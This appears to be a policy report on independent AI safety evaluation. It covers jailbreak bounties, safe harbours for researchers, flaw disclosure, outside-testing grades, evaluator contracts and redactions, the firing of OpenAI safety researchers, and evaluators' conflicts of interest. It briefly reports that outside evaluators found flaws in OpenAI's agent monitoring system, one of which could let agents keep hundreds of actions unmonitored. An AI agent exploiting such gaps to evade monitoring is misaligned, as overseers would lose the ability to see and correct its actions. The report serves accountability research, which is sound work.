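| Anthropic's model safety bounty | Up to $35,000 for a new universal jailbreak | Members of a private programme | A non-disclosure agreement; members may say that they take part |
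| Google's AI vulnerability programme | Up to $20,000, depending on the product and the flaw | Almost anyone outside sanctioned countries | Researchers choose when to publish but should warn Google first |

The credits make research cheaper but don't give researchers deeper access to the model. Masakhane, an African research community, used free OpenAI credits for Uhura, a set of science and truthfulness questions that it translated into six African languages. The team could see only the models' inputs and outputs, as any customer could. The lack of disclosed publication rules did not stop the team from publishing its results independently. But several of Uhura's co-authors worked for OpenAI, and a language benchmark is unlikely to embarrass the company. Someone planning a more damaging study can't tell from the published terms whether OpenAI would object, and would need OpenAI's approval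 for more credits afterwards.

The bounties from OpenAI and Anthropic have the opposite drawback, because researchers can attack the model's safeguards but can't publish what they find. Secrecy makes sense for a working jailbreak for biological weapons, but the restriction also prevents participants from telling other scientists how easily the safeguards failed.

Some bounties exclude the flaws that matter most to safety researchers. Meta's bounty covers privacy and security problems, such as extracting training data from a model. xAI's explicitly excludes model behaviour and AI safety. The Institute found no public bounty at DeepSeek, Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud or Mistral.

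### When a safety test breaks the rules

To find out whether a chatbot would explain how to make a nerve agent, a researcher has to ask it, probably in several deceptive ways. The company's monitoring software classifies the researcher as a customer trying to make one. Companies therefore have good reason to forbid such requests, but doing so also forbids the research.

*Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025), a policy brief from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), reports that company policies bar researchers from jailbreaking ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, even to assess threats to US national security. It adds that AI companies often block safety research through such terms or by suspending the accounts of researchers who report flaws. A researcher who loses access may be unable to finish a study or repeat its results. A lawsuit would be worse, and the possibility of one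 may lead a doctoral student to choose a different topic.

The brief contrasts this with security research on ordinary software, where researchers have voluntary promises from companies, established disclosure practices and some protection from the US Department of Justice. In July 2023, AI companies pledged to the White House that they would encourage outsiders to find and report problems. By March 2024, so little had changed that more than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter asking for a safe harbour.

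*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) proposes that developers voluntarily make two promises. A *legal safe harbour* would protect researchers from lawsuits, and a *technical safe harbour* would protect them from having their accounts closed. Both would cover good-faith research in the public interest that follows established practice for disclosing security flaws.

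The most important condition that Longpre and colleagues propose is that the company must not have sole discretion to decide whether a researcher acted in good faith. At the time, Meta and Anthropic reserved that decision to themselves, so a researcher could follow every rule, publish an embarrassing result and then learn that the company considered the work hostile.

Criminals can also claim to be researchers. Requiring people to report what they find helps a little, although a dishonest person could report one jailbreak and keep another secret. A university or other outside body could vouch for researchers before they begin, so the company would not have to guess their motives. This would work well for professors, but less well for talented amateurs.

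Even a generous promise binds only the company that makes it. Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* (2024) describes a gap in the law that Harley Geiger of the Hacking Policy Council pointed out at a workshop in October 2024. Existing protections deal with security testing, but Geiger thought that laws also needed to explicitly cover tests for bias, discrimination, toxicity and other harmful outputs. Without this change, someone who shows that an attacker can steal data through a chatbot may have more legal protection than someone who shows that the chatbot gives racist hiring advice.

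Companies have been slow to adopt the idea. Stanford HAI reported in February 2025 that none of the seven leading developers it reviewed offered comprehensive protection. Meta's bounty now includes a safe harbour for people who act in good faith and fully comply with its terms, but only for the privacy and security flaws that the bounty covers. It is unclear whether any developer has adopted both promises in full.

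### Who should hear about a flaw?

A researcher who has permission to look for flaws and finds one still has to decide whom to tell. Nicholas Carlini, then at Google DeepMind, said at the 2024 workshop that penetration testers, who break into systems to expose weaknesses, have rules for this. For AI flaws, he said, he had usually just written a paper and put it online.

Suppose a researcher discovers a way to make a model reveal private data through its API. The flaw affects both the developer and a hospital that built its appointment service on that API. If the researcher tells only the developer, the hospital may remain exposed without knowing it, but publishing immediately would alert the hospital and any attackers on the same day.

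Software companies and security researchers deal with this through coordinated disclosure. The finder reports the flaw privately, and the people responsible get time to repair it before it is made public. Avijit Ghosh of Hugging Face presented an AI version, *coordinated flaw disclosure*, at the workshop. It includes fuller documentation of each model, automated checks of reported flaws, a process for settling disputes, and a scope that expands as people find new uses for AI.

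Reports of AI flaws require a way to settle disputes because people often disagree about what counts as a flaw. A program that crashes when a user opens a file is clearly flawed, but a developer may consider an AI system's medical answer suitably cautious while a doctor considers it dangerously vague. If the developer alone decides, it can close the report without changing anything.

A report to one member of the Frontier Model Forum may reach the other five, but the finder can't see whether it does. A public system could also cover companies outside the Forum, such as Mistral. The bounties let people report some flaws privately, but it is unclear whether any developer has adopted the whole scheme Ghosh described.

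### Grading companies from the outside

Some think tanks try to improve other people's testing instead of doing their own. GovAI has set out what developers and embedded evaluators need to agree on, and RUSI has worked out how to give outsiders access securely. The Future of Life Institute tries to compare the companies in an index. For the latest edition, published in July 2026, it collected evidence on nine developers, using 37 indicators in six areas. Seven experts then graded the companies, each deciding how much weight to give each indicator.

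Three of the Institute's six risk assessment indicators cover work by outsiders, namely independent reviews of a company's safety evaluations, outside testing before release, and bug bounties. The Institute found no mention of an independent review for any of the nine models, but its findings on testing before release were more varied.

| Company and model | Outside testers reported | When they finished | Risk assessment grade |
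|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, GPT-5.5 | Five, including Apollo and the British and American government institutes, plus other red-teamers | After broad internal use began | C+ |
| Anthropic, Claude Opus 4.7 | UK AISI | Not specified | C+ |
| Google DeepMind, Gemini 3.1 Pro | Apollo, Dreadnode and Vaultis | Not specified | C+ |
| Meta, Muse Spark | Eight, including Apollo, Irregular and SecureBio | Before broad internal use | D+ |
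| xAI, Grok 4.1 | Not specified | Not specified | D− |
| Z.ai, GLM-5 | None, by its own account | Does not apply | F |
| DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud and Mistral | No public mention | Not specified | F |

In answer to a questionnaire, OpenAI disclosed that its staff were already using GPT-5.5 widely before outsiders finished testing it. An academic testing the public product could not have learned this. Because of the timing, the outside tests could not have protected anyone from the risks of that early internal use. The Institute writes that OpenAI was the only company to disclose how outside testing related to internal use, but its own grading sheet also has an entry for Meta.

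Five companies answered the survey: Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and Z.ai. The previous edition also had five respondents, out of eight companies, according to *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* (Cumming, 2025). xAI, which had the longest testing period in the Institute's comparison of 2025 models, had answered before but did not this time. The 2026 index has no information on whether outsiders tested Grok 4.1, or for how long. xAI may have stopped using outside testers, or may just have stopped answering questions about them.

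The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it cannot verify individual claims and has to assume that official reports are true. It also finds it hard to tell a company with poor safety practices from one that doesn't describe its practices. A developer could therefore raise its grade by publishing more about the same work. Rewarding companies for publishing is reasonable if the aim is transparency, but readers shouldn't treat the grade as a measure of the company's safety.

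The index can also miss good work. By June 2026, METR had published three reviews of Anthropic's risk reports, yet the index lists independent review as "Not Mentioned" for Anthropic. The entry may be technically correct, because it covers Opus 4.7 and the reviews dealt with earlier models. But someone who relied on the index would not learn about the most detailed public criticism of Anthropic's safety arguments.

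Small differences between grades mean little. OpenAI's overall score of 2.28 is a C in the table and a C+ in the accompanying text, because it falls just below the 2.3 cutoff for a C+.

### Who has the means to test?

Even an ordinary API account is of limited use to people who can't pay for thousands of runs. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently* examines this problem in twelve evaluation projects concerning Africa and three joint exercises by government institutes. Its PAAI framework covers power, access, adequacy and independence.

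Power consists of *design authority*, the authority to decide what to test and how to score it, and *infrastructure authority*, control of the computers, data, money and model access that the tests need. Access refers to the terms on which evaluators get these resources, and adequacy to whether the resulting test is rigorous and suits local conditions. Evaluators are independent if they can choose, run, publish and continue their work without anyone else's approval.

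| Arrangement | Who designs the test | Who controls the resources | Projects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extractive collaboration | Outsiders, sometimes with African input | Outsiders | 4 |
| Dependent innovation | African team | Outsiders, or the team ran no models | 5 |
| Constrained independence | African team | African team, at least partly | 3 |

Kenya's AI Safety Institute contributed to a test without controlling it. For a joint exercise published in July 2025, it wrote ten new tasks on fraud, phishing and impersonation. Singapore's institute ran them on its own platform and scored them with its own instruments. The automatic scorers disagreed with human reviewers in 15% to 41% of cases, and in most categories the disagreement was greatest for Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. The Kenyan staff were well placed to notice errors in Kiswahili but did not control the scoring. The records can't show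 that this division of work caused the errors.

As far as the published reports show, Canada's institute also did not run models in any of the three exercises, so national wealth alone does not explain which institutes did. Both countries may have chosen their roles.

A lack of money and hardware explains only part of the problem. In one fetal ultrasound study, hospitals in five African countries supplied the scans, but researchers in Spain did all the analysis, using a single ordinary graphics card. In South Africa, university researchers built a collection of more than 115,000 tweets in five languages and used it to test language models. They had no outside funding and relied on university computers, paid cloud services and volunteers, yet they were one of only two teams to reach a high level of independence.

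No team that controlled only the design got beyond partial independence. This partly reflects the framework's definition, which counts the ability to run and repeat a test as part of independence. Free credits, which developers present as a way to widen participation, leave the provider able to end the work. None of the twelve projects had secured computing power beyond its own end date.

The framework deliberately leaves out legal protection. Unequal funding probably also makes that problem worse, because a researcher at a rich university can ask its lawyers about a company's terms of service, while an independent researcher in Nairobi may have to guess what the terms allow.

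Leaving such people out also weakens safety. In an early 2025 exercise, Kenyan staff checked models' answers in Kiswahili and found that some contained a disclaimer followed by part of the harmful instructions. A developer without Kiswahili speakers could easily have counted these answers as refusals.

### What difference does uninvited research make?

None of the twelve projects reported access to a model before release or to the internals of a closed model. Their evidence came too late to influence the decision to release. Academics who test public products also can't examine unreleased models, such as the OpenAI model behind the Hugging Face attack, or check whether a company monitors its own agents.

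A small invited team can learn more about these risks than even a large group of academics without an invitation. Academics are more useful for questions about the product that people use, especially in languages and professions that the company's testers don't know well. They can also publish their complete methods for others to repeat, which invited evaluators often can't do.

Anthropic, Meta and xAI now use an academic test, Cybench, in their safety assessments. Researchers at Stanford created it as a set of hacking challenges. When Anthropic ran it on Claude Opus 4.7, the model solved 96% of the challenges on average at the first attempt. With scores that high, the test can no longer distinguish models with dangerous hacking abilities from those with very dangerous ones, and Anthropic is looking for new measures.

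It is harder to show that a published academic finding made a developer repair a model or change a policy. Ilona Cohen of HackerOne, which runs bug bounties, told the 2024 workshop that the company's programmes had made AI models safer. HackerOne has a commercial interest in that claim, and Stanford HAI's summary of the workshop doesn't identify any repairs. Meta reported far more outside testing in 2026 than in the previous index, but there is no evidence that its earlier poor grade was the reason. Developers could settle many such questions by saying when they change something because of outside research, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss.

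## Who decides which findings reach the public?

A researcher who buys access to a chatbot can publish their findings without asking the developer. Evaluators who see a company's confidential material usually can't, because they had to sign an agreement first. That agreement may give the company a say over which evidence and quotations are published, and sometimes over the whole report.

### What evaluators sign away

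OpenAI has its outside testers sign a non-disclosure agreement. That is reasonable, since no company would show its training records to someone free to pass them to a competitor. But the contract excerpts it published in November 2025 cover much more than technical secrets. They define confidential information to include anything the tester learns about OpenAI's business, products or research, along with the tester's own work product and the terms of the agreement itself. A tester bound by this wording needs OpenAI's permission even to tell readers what it has agreed not to disclose. One excerpt ends the duty of confidentiality after two years, except for trade secrets, but the model will usually be obsolete by then. OpenAI calls the excerpts illustrative, so a particular tester may have signed something different.

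Companies also review drafts. Their engineers can catch mistakes about internal systems that an outsider would miss, and they can spot secrets included by accident. But the right to refuse publication is very different from the right to comment. Under the published terms, testers need OpenAI's written approval, so the company could block a paper by not answering. Wijk and colleagues, who investigated the Hugging Face attack, also changed the structure, emphasis and tone of their report in response to OpenAI's feedback. Their conclusions were still unflattering. But a company that can't remove a bad finding may be able to persuade researchers to make it less prominent.

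Some redactions are harmless. In the same report, OpenAI removed part of the name one agent had given itself, along with some figures, because it considered them intellectual property. Redactions are more harmful when they remove the evidence and leave the conclusion, as they did in much of METR's November report on Anthropic.

Limits on quotation have a similar effect, because a company could soften a report by refusing the most vivid quotations. A paraphrase of one agent's "OH MY GOD! There is a shared message board", for example, would lose most of its force. The investigators gave OpenAI a private report with more than 100 verbatim excerpts from the agents' reasoning. OpenAI allowed thirty in the public version, so the investigators paraphrased others in curly brackets. Developers have a commercial reason to limit such excerpts, since competitors can train an imitation on a model's reasoning,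 but a few dozen more short passages would hardly have been enough for that.

Restrictions on unreleased models protect product plans. OpenAI's published terms treat a model's outputs as confidential if OpenAI has not released the model by the proposed publication date. A tester's results therefore become easier to publish once the company has decided to release the model. If the company never releases it, the tester needs special permission. OpenAI gave such permission for the research model behind the Hugging Face attack, but only after the attack had become public.

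The last means of control is withdrawal. METR let companies withdraw from its Frontier Risk Report without public notice. This probably made it easier to recruit four competitors for something new, since none had to commit before seeing METR's findings. But a company with an alarming private report has the most reason to leave. If six companies had started and the two with the weakest safeguards had left, readers would have judged the industry by the other four.

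### Four sets of terms

In the announcement quoted by ITPro, OpenAI presents public reporting as one of the main benefits of its November 2026 pilots. The terms for Apollo are clearly better on public reporting than those in the 2025 contract excerpts.

| Terms | What the company can keep out | What the evaluator can still disclose |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's published excerpts for outside testers (2025) | Any publication it has not approved in writing, including results from unreleased models | Whatever OpenAI approves |
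| METR's Frontier Risk Report (2026) | Its non-public information; it can also withdraw before approving any | METR's own conclusions, and whether redactions removed anything important to them |
| Apollo at OpenAI (November 2026) | Confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but "not simply because a finding is unfavorable" | Apollo's conclusions and limitations, how redactions affect them, and any refusal to attest |
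| Transluce at OpenAI (November 2026) | Everything about models that OpenAI uses only internally | Requests for access that OpenAI refused, and how the refusals affected Transluce's conclusions |

METR put a "redaction summary statement" at the top of the Frontier Risk Report, declaring that, except where noted, there was "no additional redacted information that was important to our conclusions". If a company had insisted on removing something important, METR could have qualified the statement, and readers would have known that the report was incomplete. Such a statement reveals no secrets, so a company with only legitimate redactions has little reason to object to it.

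However, the statement depends on METR's judgement of what is important. METR acknowledges that companies removed several interesting details that supported its main claims, and that it did not mention each removal. A redaction statement also can't cover evidence that a company never handed over.

Evaluators do not always get to make such a statement. In the summer of 2026, METR and Redwood did two pieces of work at OpenAI on different terms. For one, the Hugging Face investigation, OpenAI agreed from the start that METR and Redwood could describe the scope and terms of their engagement. They then worked out with OpenAI how to describe the redactions, and put a redaction statement on the front page.

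The terms were stricter when the two organisations attacked OpenAI's system for monitoring its own agents. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that OpenAI received 61 pages, while the public got a broad summary. OpenAI could redact the summary, and the evaluators could not independently disclose any redactions. One flaw could have let agents keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI says it has patched every flaw that affected its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood have not verified this.

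Keeping a working exploit secret can be justified, at least until the company has fixed the flaw. Preventing evaluators from telling readers whether anything is missing is much harder to justify. METR and Redwood said they expected more transparency in future evaluations.

### Apollo's attestation rule

Evaluators who work inside a company will hear things that are not in the documents. Apollo's terms, as quoted by Mowshowitz, deal with this through *attestation*, a formal confirmation from OpenAI. The process works like this:

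1. An employee tells Apollo something relevant, with OpenAI already involved if it has not approved that employee as a contact.
2. Apollo looks for independent evidence, for example in monitoring records. If it can establish the finding that way, it does not need an attestation. OpenAI may still ask it to redact confidential details.
3. If Apollo can't establish the finding independently, it needs a formal attestation from OpenAI. Once OpenAI provides one, Apollo can publish the information, again subject to redaction.
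4. If OpenAI declines, Apollo can't publish the information. It can publish the fact that OpenAI declined and explain how this limits its conclusions.

There are good reasons for such a rule. Employees misremember things, repeat rumours and sometimes know only part of the story. A company that has formally confirmed a fact also can't later dismiss it as one engineer's misunderstanding, so a confirmed finding may be more useful than an anonymous quotation.

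But asking for an attestation shows OpenAI what Apollo has heard. If only four engineers knew about a problem, OpenAI could probably work out who had talked. A refusal is also hard to interpret, because the information may be false, secret or embarrassing, or OpenAI may not have wanted to spend time checking it.

How much readers learn also depends on how precisely Apollo can describe the statement that OpenAI refused to confirm, which the quoted terms don't specify. "OpenAI declined to confirm that its monitor ran throughout March" would alert any careful reader to a possible problem, but readers would learn almost nothing from "OpenAI declined to attest to some information from staff."

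### A monitor that was off for a week

Suppose an engineer whom OpenAI has approved as a contact mentions to an evaluator that someone switched off the monitor on the company's internal agents for a week in March. The agents ran on an unreleased OpenAI model. The evaluator thinks the lapse is important, but OpenAI would prefer that it not be published.

| Terms | What the public could learn |
|---|---|
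| OpenAI's 2025 excerpts | Nothing, unless OpenAI approves publication |
| Frontier Risk Report | That METR considers some redacted information important; nothing at all if the company withdraws |
| Apollo, with records that show the gap | That the monitor was off, unless OpenAI has the detail redacted; Apollo could then explain how the redaction affected its conclusions |
| Apollo, with only the engineer's word | That OpenAI declined to attest to something, and how this limits Apollo's conclusions |
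| Transluce | Nothing about the lapse, because it concerns an internal-only model |

If Apollo can't get the monitoring records, OpenAI decides whether the public learns about the lapse. Apollo's access covers agreed models and periods, so it might not include the records for that week. Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos* (2026) reports that Apollo also has to go through OpenAI to follow up on confidential information.

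The ban on redacting a finding merely because it is unfavourable offers only limited protection. A gap in monitoring is both embarrassing and a security weakness, so OpenAI could sincerely ask for the finding to be removed on security grounds. In this example, that argument would be weak if the monitor had been running again for months, but it would be strong for a flaw that OpenAI had not yet fixed. Outsiders would have no way to check which case applied.

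The safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board could still learn of the lapse, since it will have access to complete reports and can talk to the evaluators directly, according to Infobae.

### Three dismissals at OpenAI

All of these terms assume that the engineer talks. OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, around the beginning of October 2026, about six weeks before it announced the pilots. OpenAI first said they had mishandled sensitive information "outside established company procedures", according to AFP's *OpenAI says three staffers fired for mishandling 'sensitive' info*. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, the Wall Street Journal reported that they had allegedly shared confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation. OpenAI added that the misconduct went beyond that.

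The three then published a letter to OpenAI's board and safety committees. OpenAI replied on 9 October that its investigation had found "a significant breach of trust beyond what's outlined in the letter". In the full reply, printed in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, OpenAI denied that the dismissals had anything to do with raising safety concerns and said it had never fired anyone for doing so.

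Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for the outsiders who investigated the Hugging Face attack. According to his account, quoted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), OpenAI told him orally that it was firing him because of how he had communicated with METR, but gave no details and put nothing in writing. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he wrote. He believes the real reason was his months of warnings that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think.

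Balesni says OpenAI told him he was speaking too much to outside safety organisations. He took this as an accusation of leaking intellectual property, which he denies. According to the letter, as reported in the Associated Press article *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), he was working with other companies on commitments to keep AI systems monitorable, and he removed sensitive details from material before sharing it. Wang wrote that the dismissals showed remaining staff that anyone working closely with outside safety groups could be next.

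These accounts don't settle the central facts. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Alleged Leak Of Confidential Data* notes that the early reports did not identify the information or the organisation that received it. Korbak's account suggests the recipient was METR, but nobody has publicly shown that he gave METR anything he shouldn't have, or that the other two dismissals were connected to the Hugging Face investigation. OpenAI has not explained what the further breach of trust was. Both sides could be partly right, since someone whose job is to help evaluators might break a rule while doing it, especially if the rules are vague.

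### Will employees still talk?

According to CNBC (2026), Balesni wrote that former colleagues were afraid to speak and worried that OpenAI would search their personal phones for messages to him or to outside organisations. This account is second-hand and comes from someone in a dispute with OpenAI, which rejected his characterisation. But the dismissals could make staff more cautious even if OpenAI had excellent reasons for them. Employees who don't know what the three did wrong can't be sure of avoiding it themselves, so their safest course is to tell evaluators as little as possible. Official permission may not reassure them much, since Korbak had an official role in dealing with METR.

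OpenAI may have legal reasons not to publish details about former employees, but it could still tell its current staff exactly what they may share. The three asked for this in their letter, so that "no one has to guess where the shifting lines now are", and OpenAI told staff that it strongly agreed with the letter's recommendations. The protocols it published in November partly address this by covering conversations between employees and embedded assessors, but it is less clear what they mean for someone like Balesni, whose work involved other companies.

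OpenAI's earlier conduct makes trust harder to rebuild. In April 2024 it fired two researchers for allegedly leaking information, according to Silicon's *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks*. One of them, Leopold Aschenbrenner, says he was actually fired for taking security concerns to the board. A month later, OpenAI removed contract clauses that required employees to stay silent and allowed it to take back stock options it had already granted, according to Sam Altman's account in The Decoder's *OpenAI gives US government early access to new frontier AI models*. Criticising OpenAI is less risky without those clauses, but the company can still fire someone for mishandling information.

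The law offers only limited help. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, is probably the most relevant statute for staff at OpenAI and Anthropic. As enacted, it prohibits developers from retaliating against employees responsible for handling serious safety risks if they report certain dangers or violations. The protection covers reports to the state attorney general, a federal authority, or someone inside the company with authority over the employee or the power to investigate or correct the problem. It doesn't cover reports to private evaluators such as METR and Apollo.

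The engineer in the example would therefore be safer reporting the lapse to the attorney general than mentioning it to Apollo. She would still need reasonable cause to believe either that the lapse created a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe or that it broke the Act. A breach might be easier to show if OpenAI had promised continuous monitoring in its published safety framework, because the Act requires large developers to follow their frameworks. But few people check a statute before answering an evaluator's question, so companies that want embedded evaluation to work could promise in the agreements not to punish employees for good-faith answers.

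### METR's own rules

Evaluators also restrict what their own staff can see and say. METR described its confidentiality policy in February 2026. When a developer gives it access to an unreleased model, METR generates an animal codename such as "playful-panda", which staff use even when everyone in the conversation knows which model it is. Only the researchers working on an evaluation can see what the model writes. New employees practise answering awkward questions in mock interviews.

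Some of the rules guard against less obvious leaks. Staff should not confirm that METR *lacks* access to a model, since a few such denials would reveal which models it can access. They should also avoid public prediction markets on subjects where they may have inside knowledge.

METR's most important rule for accountability bars staff from commenting on AI companies on the basis of non-public information. They may report that one company's model outperformed another's in METR's tests, or point out that a published safety policy lacks something METR recommends. Outside official communications, they should not say that a particular company has nothing close to some level of ability. The rule protects METR's access and stops employees from presenting half-remembered confidential information as expert opinion. But METR is one of the few outside organisations that have seen inside several leading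 companies, and its staff can't use that experience to tell a journalist which company worries them most.

### What should evaluators always disclose?

The Canadian institute that wants evaluators to withhold jailbreak details has also proposed a minimum for what they disclose. ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, published by the Canadian department for innovation and science, recommends that evaluators disclose at least:

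- what the evaluation is for and which uses of the model it covers;
- what they measured, and how;
- which version of the model they tested, with its settings;
- the uncertainty and limits of the results;
- potential conflicts of interest, including their relationship with the developer.

The fourth item can change how readers understand a score. If a model answers 83 of 100 questions correctly, the 95% confidence interval runs from 74% to 89%, so a rival that answers 87 correctly may be no better. OpenAI also wants evaluators to state which claim their set-up was meant to test.

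The Canadian institute recommends that evaluators give different levels of detail to the public, to trusted bodies such as governments, and to the developer, which may need a full description of a weakness to fix it. Its reasons for withholding material are public safety and the validity of the test. OpenAI's contract terms allow a finding to be removed to protect a company's commercial secrets, which neither reason would justify.

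The list does not fully cover contracts. An evaluator could disclose all five items without mentioning that the developer had approved the text or removed the most important evidence. The institute could fix this by asking evaluators to disclose whether the developer could block publication, whether it removed anything important, and which requests for access or confirmation it refused. METR, Apollo and Transluce have each already obtained permission to disclose at least one of these, and none of these disclosures requires anyone to reveal a secret.

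## Who pays the evaluators, and can they be independent?

The Canadian institute advises evaluators to disclose conflicts of interest, and they would often have several. The most obvious is a fee from the developer. Koivula and Tlaie (2025), in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, cite the accounting firm Arthur Andersen, which audited the energy company Enron while earning millions from it in consulting fees. When signs of fraud appeared, Andersen ignored them. They also worry about evaluators who own shares in an AI company or may later work for one. Some of the people best qualified to evaluate models come from AI companies, and they usually can't sell their shares for some time.

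| Tie to the developer | How it could soften a report | Where it comes up |
|---|---|---|
| Fees | The developer may not renew the contract | Accenture at Anthropic |
| Other business | Bad findings may hurt sales | Accenture, which sells services built on Anthropic's Claude |
| Free use of models | The evaluator would struggle to pay for its tests | METR |
| Shares | The evaluator's staff or owners lose money if the developer does badly | Staff recruited from AI companies |
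| Shared donors and friends | Criticism may offend people the evaluator relies on or likes | METR |
| Hope of a job or a takeover | The developer may lose interest | Goodfire at OpenAI |
| The developer's power to end access | There may be no next evaluation | Almost everyone |

A fee can influence a report even if the contract doesn't tie payment to the findings. Suppose a developer pays an evaluator $20 million a year, and a harsh report would cut the chance of renewal from 90% to 60%. The report would cost the evaluator an expected $6 million of next year's income. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, told CNBC that an auditor with an unfavourable report has to ask, "Is my business going to dry up?" An unpaid evaluator has a similar problem because it could lose access.

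### Accenture at Anthropic

In September 2026, Anthropic announced that a team led by Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, would work inside Anthropic to test its models and safeguards and assess alignment. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) states that each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for this work, though Accenture describes its own investment more loosely as spending on AI safety. Anthropic pays Accenture directly for its evaluation work, but Anthropic's planned investment is not the fee, and it is unclear how much of that money will go to Accenture.

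Anthropic and Accenture were already business partners. In December 2025, Anthropic (2025) announced a joint business group and plans to train about 30,000 Accenture staff on Claude. The companies have also jointly launched a cybersecurity platform, which Accenture markets as Cyber.AI. This partnership creates a bigger conflict of interest than the evaluation fee alone, because Accenture makes money when its clients adopt Claude, and a finding that Claude is unsafe would make it harder to sell.

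Anthropic defends its deal with Accenture on the grounds that the work is urgent and nobody has settled how to fund it. In the long term, it wants the money to come from pooled or government sources, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*. The deal is also non-exclusive, so Anthropic can use other evaluators and Accenture can work for other developers.

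Accenture's size also counts in its favour. Its revenue was about $70 billion in its 2025 financial year, so even $200 million a year from Anthropic would be only about 0.3% of the total, and Accenture could afford to lose the contract. In October, Anthropic wrote that evaluators should not hold equity in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. Accenture as a whole probably passes the financial part of that test. But the team that writes the report may not if Anthropic is its largest client, and Andersen also had many other clients when it failed as Enron's auditor.

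Accenture announced a similar commercial partnership with OpenAI a few days before the one with Anthropic, according to Constellation Research's *Anthropic, OpenAI look to Accenture for partner scale* (2025). The two partnerships give Accenture less reason to favour Anthropic over OpenAI, but a reason to be lenient with both.

### METR's donors and friends

METR does not take money from the companies it evaluates. In August 2026, it announced that it had raised around $71 million in commitments in six months. CNBC reports that METR received $13.6 million in total contributions for 2024. Infobae's *Quién está detrás de METR, la organización que Anthropic propone* (2026) lists the Sijbrandij Foundation, Schmidt Sciences, the Packard Foundation and Pew Charitable Trusts among its funders, along with organisations linked to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that has spent heavily on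 research into AI risk.

METR does accept free use of the companies' models, which would otherwise be a large expense for a small non-profit. An intruder who got hold of a METR key in March 2026 used about $600,000 of free credits in three weeks. A year at that rate would cost about $10 million, roughly three quarters of what METR raised in 2024. METR's own use may be higher or lower.

With $71 million, METR could pay for much of that use itself. But it can't buy access to an unreleased model or to a company's monitoring records, because the companies don't sell it. This dependence is probably more serious than the free credits, and METR has admitted that its need for good relations with the companies affects what it writes.

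David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, questions METR's independence for a different reason, its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. METR replies that it takes no funding from AI companies or their executives. That addresses concerns about fees but not Sacks's objection, because it doesn't cover Anthropic's investors.

The best-known version of the complaint about investors comes from Kevin Bass, a Substack author whose post drew nearly 5 million views. According to Protos' *Viral report alleges Anthropic’s AI safety watchdog conflicted*, Bass claims that Anthropic shares donated by Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, help fund Good Ventures and Coefficient Giving, two philanthropic organisations that support METR. Protos did not check the claim. It cites a Forbes estimate that the donated stake was at most 0.8% of Anthropic, which could be worth over $7 billion at the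 company's May 2026 valuation.

Moskovitz replied that the shares are entirely in his foundation and bring him no personal benefit. Alexander Berger, who runs Coefficient Giving, wrote that the shares did not literally go to his organisation. Even if both replies are true, part of the problem remains, because a foundation with billions of dollars in one company's shares has more to give away when the company does well.

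But the shares could influence a METR report only if METR's staff worried that harsh findings would reduce their own grants, by lowering Anthropic's value or annoying a donor. Nobody has shown that they worry about this, and METR's critical reviews of Anthropic's risk reports in May and November 2026 are some evidence that they don't. In both reviews, however, METR accepted Anthropic's conclusion that the risk was low, which a critic could say is the conclusion that matters most to investors.

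The personal ties are better documented, because METR disclosed them. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, quotes METR's statement that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to AI company employees, and that it works from Constellation, a research centre that also hosts some AI lab staff. Gyges credits METR for its candour but thinks an accounting firm with such ties would probably have to recuse itself. For example, an accountant who had lived with or dated the people under audit would normally have a conflict of interest.

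This objection is stronger than the one about donors. An evaluator can find it awkward to criticise people she sees socially even if she never thinks about how her findings affect share prices. But METR also hires from these circles. Its staff include former employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, who know from experience how such companies work. Excluding everyone with such ties would leave few people able to do the job. METR could instead keep anyone with close ties to a company off the team that examines it, and publish that rule.

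Gyges also argues that METR has too few staff to check Anthropic, and that Anthropic could revoke any authority METR has over it. More careful hiring wouldn't fix either problem.

### OpenAI's approach to Goodfire

OpenAI reportedly considered buying Goodfire a few months before choosing it as one of its four assessors. IT之家's *OpenAI 与 Goodfire 达成 AI 安全合作，此前曾探讨超 50 亿美元收购*, a Chinese summary of a report by The Information, says OpenAI contacted Goodfire several times in the summer of 2026, while it was investigating incidents involving its models. Sam Altman took part in the talks. A senior OpenAI manager proposed buying the company for more than $5 billion or working with it commercially in some other way. The two sides did not agree on a sale.

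The story is plausible, but its sources are unnamed. Mowshowitz also mentions the approach, but he relies on The Information too, so his account doesn't independently confirm it. The price would have been at least four times the $1.25 billion valuation Goodfire gave in *Understanding, Learning From, and Designing AI* when it announced its previous funding round.

Goodfire's managers reportedly thought the company could be worth more in the long run if it stayed independent and sold its technology to several AI developers. Turning down OpenAI's $5 billion offer is decent evidence that OpenAI can't easily buy Goodfire's loyalty. But Goodfire's business plan depends on AI developers as customers, and its shareholders could gain nearly $4 billion over the last valuation if OpenAI repeated the offer. A report that embarrassed OpenAI might make a new offer less likely.

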